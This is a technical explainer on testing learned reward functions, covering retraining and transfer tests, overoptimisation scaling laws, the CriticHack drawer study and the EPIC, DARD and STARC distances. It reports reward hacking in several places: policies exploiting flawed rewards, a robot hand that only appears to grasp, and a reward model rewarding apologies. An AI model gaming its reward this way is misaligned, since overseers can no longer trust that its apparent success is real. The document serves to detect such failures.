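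Longer co-training was not always harmful. On a smaller grid with a reward of 10 in one corner, McKinney and colleagues saw no significant drop in the retrained policies' performance, although one measure of distance from the ground truth got worse after 400,000 steps. They suspect that in such a simple world the co-trained policy either finds the best route or explores too little for reward learning to work, so subtle failures are unlikely. They also warn that ensembles and less training between rounds, which helped in their small experiments, may not be the right changes at larger scale.

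Results from other tasks are mixed too. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) froze learned rewards for two simulated walking robots and trained new policies from scratch. On the two-legged robot, the retrained policies were typically slightly worse than the co-trained ones. On the four-legged robot, policies retrained on the paper's dynamics-aware rewards did better than the co-trained ones at some amounts of feedback, while those retrained on a standard reward were sometimes better and sometimes worse. A retraining failure in HalfCheetah is therefore no reason to expect failure on every task, and a success on one task is little evidence about the next.

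### Changing the environment

Retraining in the original environment cannot expose an error that this environment hides, such as the swap of B and C, which appears only if somebody locks room A. In a *transfer test*, the researcher makes such changes systematically, freezing the learned function, changing the layout, the dynamics or the agent's body, and training a new policy there. The researcher also trains a second policy on the ground-truth reward in the same changed environment as a control, since a harder environment would lower both returns. Fu and colleagues used new agents and environments to test their adversarial method, which learns a separate reward term. Gleave and colleagues moved a wall in PointMaze, a simulated maze.

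A learned reward can fail a transfer test because of an ambiguity that no data from the original environment could have resolved, as with the two reward functions that agree only while the floor is slippery. Such a failure matters only if the robot will meet the new conditions, so the researcher should test changes that could plausibly happen where the robot will work.

### Training for longer

A learned reward function may work when a policy is trained on it lightly but fail when the policy is trained on it more heavily. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of responses. They then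 optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the ground-truth score.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀ is

KL = E[ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

where x is a prompt, y is a response, and the average runs over responses that the trained policy gives. If each of those responses was half as likely under the starting policy, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues used its square root, d = √KL.

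They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, which gives a KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With the starting policy's score set to 0, the ground-truth scores followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted for each method and reward model. The α term describes the early gains, and the β term describes how quickly further optimisation eats into them.

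The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve runs as follows.

| Responses drawn (n) | KL | d | Ground-truth score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
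| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten responses, and past about 1,400, each extra response reduces it on average. Halving β would double both the distance to the peak and the peak's height. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing than if they had only fitted it to existing data. But the curves describe averages, and single prompts can behave quite differently. One prompt asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, the one with the highest learned reward was "a sponge". Among a hundred, it was a response about a tornado, which had a higher learned reward than "a sponge" but a much lower ground-truth score. Among 30,000, it was a pothole,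 which had the highest ground-truth score in their sample.

The shape of the curve helps to diagnose the fault. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, selecting for a high learned reward would still raise the true reward. If the noise varied as much as the true reward, each extra point of learned reward would bring half a point of true reward on average. The only symptom would be smaller gains than the learned reward predicted. A falling curve needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be that optimisation produces responses unlike the reward model's training data, and the model's scores mean less for those responses. The explanation for the two-room grid is similar.

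Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher ground-truth scores after optimisation. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their ground-truth scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers suspected this result depended on their training settings.

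KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n sampling to get the same improvement. The experiments also cannot detect errors in human judgements, since another model replaced the humans. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as though it had grasped a ball, and a curve based on that feedback would have kept rising.

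### How the curves have held up

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and mostly one set of prompts, but later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse, so longer responses were probably not the only cause.

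Gao and colleagues had found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(K, ln M)

where K is the permitted KL and M is the number of comparisons. The data therefore set a ceiling, and a developer should let the policy move further only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More data helps, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

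Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The peak scores closely fitted a straight line in √(ln M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest reward model, however, ln M fitted about equally well, and the tests favoured the square root only for larger models trained on noise-free comparisons. They used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses instead of training policies, and they used no human judgements, so the formula is still untested for ordinary RLHF.

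Developers often respond to over-optimisation by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's responses and training again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds with small language models, using eight random seeds for most settings. In the first round, the ground-truth score collapsed below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. Later rounds avoided the collapse, but some over-optimisation remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third.

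Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best. When Wolf and colleagues instead drew a sample from all rounds that was no larger than a single round's data, it did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. In their setting, the quantity of data therefore seems to have mattered more than its breadth.

Their results also complicate the comparison between co-trained and retrained policies. Restarting from the original language model in every round was more robust than continuing with the latest policy, which often failed to recover once it had over-optimised. The co-trained policy in HalfCheetah made a poor reward function look good, but here a policy carried over from earlier rounds could make an improved one look bad, because it had already learned to exploit the previous reward functions.

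Another possible remedy is to change the reward model while the policy trains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to score responses highly if they contained apologies. The paper's method updates the reward model with information from the policy's internal activations, so that the policy has no fixed pattern to exploit. This may produce a better language model, but the policy is again co-trained with the reward model, so testing whether the final reward model is sound still requires freezing it and training another policy on it.

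Outside simulations, developers have no ground-truth reward to compare with the learned one. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the practical symptom of over-optimisation as a learned reward that keeps rising while held-out evaluations or human judgements get worse. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, 2025) recommends using the degree of over-optimisation to help design benchmarks, but not as the end goal.

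### When success and failure rise together

A policy can have a fault that its rising ground-truth score does not show. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The learned reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the robot against a written instruction. As a control, they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's signal of whether the middle drawer had opened. They later ran policies trained with each reward on a real arm without further training.

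| Policy | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the real arm | Wrong drawer on the real arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the ground truth | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The wrong-drawer column shows that the robot was learning to open the upper drawer as well as the correct one, and the control shows that this was not just a side effect of learning to open drawers. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed this and concluded that Robometer was working.

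Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. This policy multiplies each trajectory's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Under light optimisation, any outcome whose average reward is above the average for all attempts therefore becomes more common. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was only 0.32 because most achieved little. Training should therefore make wrong-drawer failures more common as well as successes, even though successes score slightly higher.

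The averages imply that the remaining attempts scored about 0.18. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome, an illustrative β of 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. This pattern is close to what happened in training. Under stronger optimisation, the very highest scores matter most. If these belong to wrong-drawer failures, success eventually falls, producing the familiar over-optimisation curve.

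This explanation leads to a check that requires no training. The engineer runs the starting policy, sorts its attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and checks whether the wrong-object failures score above the attempts they would replace. The check was correct in all nine of the paper's main studies, and the researchers made the prediction beforehand in seven of them. In a block-stacking task, the check flagged one of three block arrangements. Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

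The check works only for a failure that someone has named and that the starting policy sometimes commits. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that full training also creates new behaviour, which the formula cannot predict from the starting policy's attempts. Their studies cover two tasks, each with an obvious wrong object.

### What a good retraining test varies

Both policy training and reward learning depend on random seeds. If five policies trained on the same frozen reward function all fail in the same way, the function is probably the cause. If two fail and three succeed, chance in policy training plays a part. Repeating reward learning with new seeds shows how often the learning method produces a bad function. McKinney and colleagues' fifty retrained policies per setting test ten reward functions, so they count as ten independent results for the method, not fifty.

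Retraining with a different algorithm can expose both kinds of misleading result. If a second algorithm succeeds where the first failed, the first result was a false alarm about the reward. A stronger algorithm may also find an exploit that a weaker one missed. McKinney and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues on hand-written rewards, where more capable agents sometimes earned more of the written reward but did worse at the real task.

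The environment should vary in ways that remove the agent's usual best option or send it to states that the training clips rarely showed, such as the outside half of the grid. Engineers should also train past the point where they would normally stop and record the ground-truth score along the way, because they cannot tell from one final score whether the policy is still improving or already past its peak. It also helps to record the return under the learned reward and to count the most worrying failures separately from successes.

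Testing ten reward functions with five seeds, two algorithms and three environments requires 300 training runs. That is feasible in gridworlds but not for a large language model, where even one run can take too much compute for routine testing.

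## How can two reward functions be compared without training a policy?

An engineer who knows the ground-truth reward can compare it with the learned function directly, one step at a time. This takes far less compute than 300 training runs, and it can cover steps that no trained policy takes. The comparison has to detect harmful differences while ignoring harmless ones, such as potential shaping and positive scaling.

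### Why subtraction and correlation mislead

The simplest comparison is to average the size of the difference between the two rewards over every step. The two-state environment with a discount factor of 0.5 shows how this method can go wrong. Reward A gives 1 for every step that ends in state 1, and reward B is a shaped version of A with the same best policies. Reward C gives 1 for every step that ends in state 0, so its best policy is the worst one under A.

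| Step | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average difference between A and B is (0 + 1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1. The average difference between A and C is also 1, so subtraction gives the same result for a harmless change (B) and a complete reversal of the task (C). Multiplying A by ten is also harmless, but it gives an average difference of 4.5.

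The *Pearson correlation* ρ measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a rising straight line, on a range from −1 to 1, and does not depend on scale or added constants. Between A and C it is −1, which is correct. Between A and B it is only 0.71, although the two are equivalent. If the potential of state 1 is −10 instead of 2, the four shaped rewards become 0, −4, 10 and 6, and their correlation with A falls to −0.37. Shaping can also hide a real disagreement. If A and C are both shaped with the same very large potential, the shaping terms dominate and the correlation approaches 1.

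### Removing the shaping

Gleave and colleagues compare reward functions without training a policy by using the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC converts each reward function to a *canonical form*, which is the same for all shaped versions of that function, then computes the correlation between the canonical forms.

Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and landing in a random state, and let m̄ be the average of m over random states. The canonical form of a reward function R is

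C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

The random states and actions come from fixed distributions that the engineer chooses. Shaping R with a potential Φ, whose average over the random states is Φ̄, changes each term of the canonical form as follows.

| Term | Change due to shaping |
| --- | --- |
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γm(s′) | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| −m(s) | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γm̄ | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

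The changes add up to zero. The term −m(s) cancels the potential of the state the agent leaves, γm(s′) cancels the potential of the state it enters, and −γm̄ cancels the remaining constants. The engineer doesn't need to know Φ or whether anyone has shaped the reward.

In the two-state environment, with both states equally likely, reward A has m(0) = m(1) = m̄ = 0.5, so its canonical form is A minus 0.5. Reward B has m(0) = 1, m(1) = −1 and m̄ = 0.

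| Step | Reward B | 0.5 × m(s′) | −m(s) | Canonical B | Canonical A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 0 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The canonical forms of A and B coincide.

### From correlation to distance

EPIC turns the correlation between the two canonical forms into a *Pearson distance*:

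D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Rewards A and B have a raw Pearson distance of 0.38 but an EPIC distance of 0. Reward C has the same canonical form as A but with every sign reversed, so its EPIC distance from A is 1, the maximum.

If both sets of numbers are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, D is half the root-mean-square difference between them. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two functions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. It is called a *pseudometric* because, unlike an ordinary distance, it can be zero between two different functions. The square root makes small disagreements look larger than they do as correlations, so a correlation of 0.98 becomes a distance of 0.1.

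Two pairs of reward functions on a three-by-three grid show which differences EPIC ignores and which it detects. Sparse and Dense look quite different when drawn on the grid, but their EPIC distance is 0 because Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse. Path and Cliff have the same best policy as long as the agent always moves where it intends to, so training a policy on each would suggest that they are equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. The difference matters on a slippery floor, where the best policy for Cliff is to walk along the top row for a penalty of 1 rather than risk a fall with a penalty of 4.

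### Choosing the steps to compare

The correlation depends on which steps the engineer includes and how often each appears, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. In a small environment the engineer can include every step once, but usually the engineer runs some policy and records the steps. The random states and actions for the canonical form then come from the same recording.

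These averages include steps from one state to another that the agent may be unable to take. Gleave and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a step that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But a neural network isn't trained on impossible steps, so its outputs for them may be unreliable.

Averaging over broad distributions limits the effect of any single wrong output. With 100 equally likely states, four equally likely actions and a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 10 in the reward for one step changes the correction terms by at most 0.025. The same error would have a much larger effect if the averages covered only a few states.

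A low-precision version of EPIC took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons in PointMass, where an agent accelerates left or right along a line. Training the policies needed for the same comparisons would have taken over four hours, even with only three random seeds.

### What a small distance guarantees

For environments with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the learned reward has a regret under the ground truth of at most

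16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the ground-truth reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the best policies for the two reward functions. At every moment, each policy's probability of taking a given step is at most K times that step's probability under the coverage distribution.

The proof uses the EPIC distance to bound the average disagreement over the covered steps. If a policy concentrates on the worst of those steps, the average disagreement on its steps can be up to K times as large. Summing this over time with discounting gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). The remaining constants come from comparing two policies and from undoing the canonical form and the rescaling.

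The bound can be very loose. In the two-state environment, each of the four steps makes up a quarter of the coverage distribution, while A's best policy soon takes only the step from 1 to 1, so K is 4. With ‖R‖ = 0.71 and γ = 0.5, the regret is at most 90.5 × D. Regret there cannot exceed 2, so the bound is useful only if D is below about 0.022, which requires a correlation above 0.999. On a grid of 400 cells with four actions, K can reach 1,600 even if the engineer leaves out all impossible steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, ‖R‖ × D is then multiplied by about 2.6 million.

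The bound is loose because it assumes the worst at every stage, including that the policies go where the functions disagree and that every disagreement lowers return. A large distance may also be harmless. If the agent's actions don't affect where it goes and the rewards don't depend on the action, every policy has zero regret under every reward function. Skalse and colleagues later criticised EPIC's guarantee and proposed distances that bound worst-case regret from above and below.

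The condition on K is also hard to check. The coverage distribution must include every step the best policy for the learned reward would take, and the engineer usually can't know those steps without training that policy. If the distribution omits any of them, no finite K exists, so there is no bound. For continuous environments, Gleave and colleagues replace K with a measure of how far the policies' steps are from the covered ones, and they assume rewards change only gradually between nearby steps.

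### Two alternatives to EPIC

*Episode-return correlation* is simpler. The engineer collects whole trajectories, computes each one's return under both reward functions, and takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. The trajectory-ranking score from *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* is closely related.

Most of the effect of shaping cancels out in whole returns, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states. Shaping has no effect on the correlation if all trajectories start in the same state and never end, but it does if the starting state varies. In the two-state environment, the three policies discussed earlier have identical returns under A and B from state 0. Pooling their returns from both starting states lowers the correlation to 0.70 and gives a distance of 0.39, even though A and B are equivalent. With larger potentials,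 this distance can take almost any value between 0 and 1, because the starting state then accounts for nearly all the variation in the returns.

Gleave and colleagues found that in PointMass, where the agent starts in a random state, the episode-return distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56, while the EPIC distance was less than 0.001. The simpler episode-return method did better in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71, the value for no correlation, between rewards for running and rewards for backflips, whereas episode-return correlation reflected the fact that some of these rewards favoured the same direction of movement.

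The second alternative searches for the *nearest equivalent reward*, which is the shaped and rescaled version of one function that is closest to the other, and measures the remaining difference. It then divides by the difference that would remain if the first function were zero everywhere, so that the result doesn't depend on the second function's scale. Searching over versions of both functions at once would not help, because shrinking both towards zero makes any two functions look identical.

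This distance measures the right quantity, but computing it requires training another neural network to represent the potential. In PointMass, this training took over eight hours for the 25 comparisons and still gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards. In larger environments, the computed distance was often above 1, which is impossible for the exact distance.

### The PointMaze experiment

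Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts policy performance in PointMaze, where a small ball has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four reward functions from data generated with the ground-truth reward. One came from regression on the true rewards, one from comparisons of short trajectories, and two from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Only one of the two adversarial functions could depend on the action as well as the state.

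One experiment measured each reward function's distance from the ground-truth reward on steps from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two. New policies were then trained on the frozen reward functions, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table also includes Mirage, a deliberately flawed reward function. Returns closer to zero are better.

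| Reward function | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixed steps | Co-trained return | Retrained return | Return in altered maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
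| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, the two learned reward functions close to the ground truth produced good policies, and the two distant ones produced bad policies. EPIC distances computed from steps recorded in the original maze therefore correctly predicted which functions would produce bad policies in the altered one. The distances also followed regret closely while the reward models were still training.

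The final results separate only two good functions from two very bad ones, though, and give little evidence about finer differences. The reward function learned by regression was closer to the ground truth than the one learned by the comparison method, but training on the latter gave better results in the altered maze. It even gave better results than training on the ground truth, presumably because the ground-truth reward was harder for the training algorithm to optimise there.

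The adversarial functions show the same gap between co-trained and retrained policies that McKinney and colleagues later studied in HalfCheetah. The co-trained policies performed about as well as the expert, so the problem was visible in the EPIC distances but not in the policies' returns. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these reward functions were reasonable on the steps that the co-trained policies took and wrong elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with the state-and-action function's EPIC distance of 0.93 on the expert's steps, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.73. The co-trained policy may instead have learned its behaviour from earlier versions of the reward that supported it, unlike the final version.

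EPIC was less sensitive to the choice of steps than the other measures. Under EPIC, the state-only adversarial function was about eight times as far from the ground truth as the comparison-based one on random steps, and five times as far on expert steps. From random to expert steps, the same ratio fell from 96 to 2 with the nearest-equivalent distance and from 22 to 1.5 with episode-return correlation.

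Even so, a bad enough choice of steps can make EPIC useless. When the researchers confined a random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the distance for the reward function learned by regression rose to 0.705, nearly the same as for the state-only adversarial function and higher than for the other adversarial one.

### A flaw outside the covered steps

Mirage is the same as the ground-truth reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a larger reward than the goal does. A policy trained on Mirage heads for that spot and does as badly as the policies trained on the adversarial functions. But a random policy rarely gets there and the expert has no reason to go, so on steps taken by these two policies, Mirage looks closer to the ground truth than any learned function does. The mixed policy often gets around the wall with the expert's help and then wanders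 off at random, and on its steps the distance between Mirage and the ground truth is 0.397.

The EPIC distance depends heavily on how often the bad steps appear in the coverage distribution, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a learned reward equals the true reward except on a small fraction of steps, where it has an error ten times the true reward's standard deviation and unrelated to the true reward. If those steps make up one in 10,000 of the coverage distribution, the EPIC distance is about 0.05, and if they make up one in 100, it is 0.38. The reward function is the same in both cases, and an agent that discovers the error will return to it repeatedly.

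Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that covers all plausible steps and includes few impossible ones. They also note that any test that treats the reward function as a black box, including policy training, gives information only about the steps it visits. The mixed policy worked well on Mirage, but they had built Mirage and knew where the flaw was. When the flaw is unknown, adding steps from a policy trained on the learned reward is a sensible precaution, because training steers the policy toward spots like the one in Mirage. This requires some of the training that the comparison was meant to avoid.

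### How researchers use EPIC now

EPIC remains in use. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers distances of this kind particularly suitable when a dataset already contains ground-truth rewards. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports EPIC distances to the true reward for all its methods and environments. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how far image-judging reward models are from the ground truth, before and after extra training. The distance fell substantially in every environment, which the paper takes as evidence that the reward model itself had improved.

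*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC as the main measure in a benchmark for predicting progress towards a goal. The benchmark computes the EPIC distance within each trajectory, then averages across trajectories. Because EPIC uses correlation, which ignores scale and added constants, a model could score perfectly within each trajectory while giving failed attempts more reward than successful ones.

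*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems where a language model writes a reward function in code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code. Later revisions brought smaller gains, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. The paper points to an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence for this explanation.

The same study found flaws in the reward functions that come with its test environments. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. Hand-scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. A learned function at distance 0 from such a reward would have the same flaws.

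### Comparing rewards without a ground truth

Sometimes a ground-truth reward exists but takes a lot of resources to evaluate. Gleave and colleagues suggest evaluating it a limited number of times, fitting a proxy that is easier to evaluate, and comparing all learned functions with the proxy. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the ground truth and a learned function is 0.10 from the proxy, then by the triangle inequality the learned function is at most 0.15 from the ground truth. This guarantee requires a known limit on the proxy's error. A proxy trained on a large set of human judgements has no known limit, because nobody can measure its distance from what people want.

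Human labels can also serve as the ground truth. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to reward a simulated humanoid according to how well a camera image of it matched a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They labelled a set of states as kneeling or not and measured the EPIC distance between these labels and the reward. If a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the canonical form just subtracts the average reward, so EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance.

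The distance fell smoothly across four CLIP models of increasing size. But policies trained on the three smaller models never succeeded at kneeling, while those trained on the largest always did. The drop in distance reflected improvement in the reward, but it didn't indicate how small the distance had to be for training to work.

An engineer without a ground-truth reward function or labels can use EPIC distances to look for clusters of similar learned reward functions. Gleave and colleagues proved a regret bound which suggests that the engineer could then inspect one function closely and extend some of the conclusions to the rest of its cluster.

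Learned rewards that cluster together may share an error. Suppose each learned reward is the sum of the true reward, an error shared by all the models, and a little independent noise, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.1. Any two models are 0.15 apart, but each is 0.39 from the true reward. Training more models on the same data would enlarge the cluster without moving it closer to the true reward.

A shared error can come from a mistaken assumption about people, from the training data, or from what the judges can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an AI judge scored video clips whose camera angle hid the outcome that mattered, and the researchers noticed only when they inspected the clips themselves. Several judges watching the same clips could have agreed and all been wrong. A cluster of reward functions is therefore more convincing when its members come from different data,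 people and learning methods.

Disagreement is easier to interpret. If the distance between two learned reward functions is 0.4, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is at least 0.2 from the true reward function on the steps compared, whatever the true function is.

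## Which reward distances limit the loss from optimising the wrong reward?

EPIC's canonical form depends partly on rewards for steps that no agent could take, where a neural network's outputs are unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward for this step could be almost anything, so EPIC can report a large distance between a good reward function and the ground truth.

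EPIC can also have the opposite problem, giving a tiny distance to a reward function that trains the worst possible policy. Wulfe and colleagues address only impossible steps. The STARC distances mentioned earlier have guarantees about the loss itself.

### Comparing steps that can happen

Wulfe and colleagues call their method the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It needs a *transition model*, a program that predicts where each action leads. For a step from s to s′, the transformed reward is

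R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here A is a random action, S′ is the state it leads to from s, and S″ is the state it leads to from s′. The bracketed terms cancel the potentials, as EPIC's do, and DARD then uses the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

Only the last term can still involve an impossible step, because it pairs a neighbour of s with a neighbour of s′. In such a step, a robot might move a few centimetres too far, but it would not cross the room.

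Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent travels to a goal while avoiding randomly moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. For each reward function, the table gives its distance from the ground-truth reward, measured on steps from a random policy, and the ground-truth return of a policy trained on it, averaged over five seeds.

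| Reward function | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, with impossible steps in training | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
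| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The reward function in the third row is correct on every step the agent can take and random on all others. Policies trained on it do well, but its EPIC distance from the ground truth is large because EPIC also compares rewards on impossible steps. The ordinary regression model has the same problem. Adding impossible steps to its training data almost eliminates the distance, but doing so requires correct rewards for events that nobody has seen.

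The Bouncing Balls result is partly due to the experiment's design, because Wulfe and colleagues gave the reward network the squared distance between the two states as an input, expecting it to cause trouble on impossible steps. Reacher is a fairer test, since the network there received only the two states and the action. EPIC's errors were smaller on Reacher, but it still ranked the comparison-based reward slightly ahead of the regression model, which produced a far better policy. DARD ranked the two correctly on both random and expert steps.

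DARD's numbers are still hard to interpret on their own. In Reacher, a reward function at a distance of 0.050 produced a policy with a return of 82, while one at 0.064 produced a policy with a return of 33. On the expert's steps, the regression model that trained the good policy had a distance of 0.184. An engineer could use DARD to rank these reward functions, but no single threshold would separate the good ones from the bad across both sets of steps.

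The transition model can be a neural network. In most tests, a learned model gave almost the same distances as the accurate one. On expert steps in Reacher, it gave smaller distances, such as 0.143 instead of 0.184, because the reward functions were very sensitive to small errors in the predicted position. A poor transition model can therefore make reward functions look more similar than they are.

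DARD also works badly when the reward changes smoothly and each step is short, as in PointMaze. It measures a step's reward relative to the rewards of other steps available nearby. If these are all nearly the same, little remains after the subtraction except the network's noise.

Skalse and colleagues' more basic objection is that DARD's transformed reward is generally not a shaped version of the original, because its last term depends jointly on s and s′, which a potential cannot do. Nobody has shown that the transformed reward even ranks policies in the same order as the original. Wulfe and colleagues give no bound on regret, so a small DARD distance is useful evidence that two rewards will train similar policies, but does not guarantee it.

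### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions. Each distance puts both functions into a canonical form, rescales them to a common size, and measures how far apart they are.

The canonical form has to remove both shaping and the redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes. EPIC and DARD remove only shaping. The simplest STARC form is *value-adjusted levelling*:

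c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S′)]

The average is over the next states S′ that action a can lead to. The policy π can be any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and Vπ(s) is its expected return from state s under the reward R.

The result is the advantage of action a over the policy π, which is how much more the agent gains by taking a once and then following π than by following π throughout. Shaping lowers Vπ(s) by Φ(s) in every state, which cancels the potentials in the reward. Averaging over outcomes removes the effect of redistribution. Two reward functions have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in these two harmless ways.

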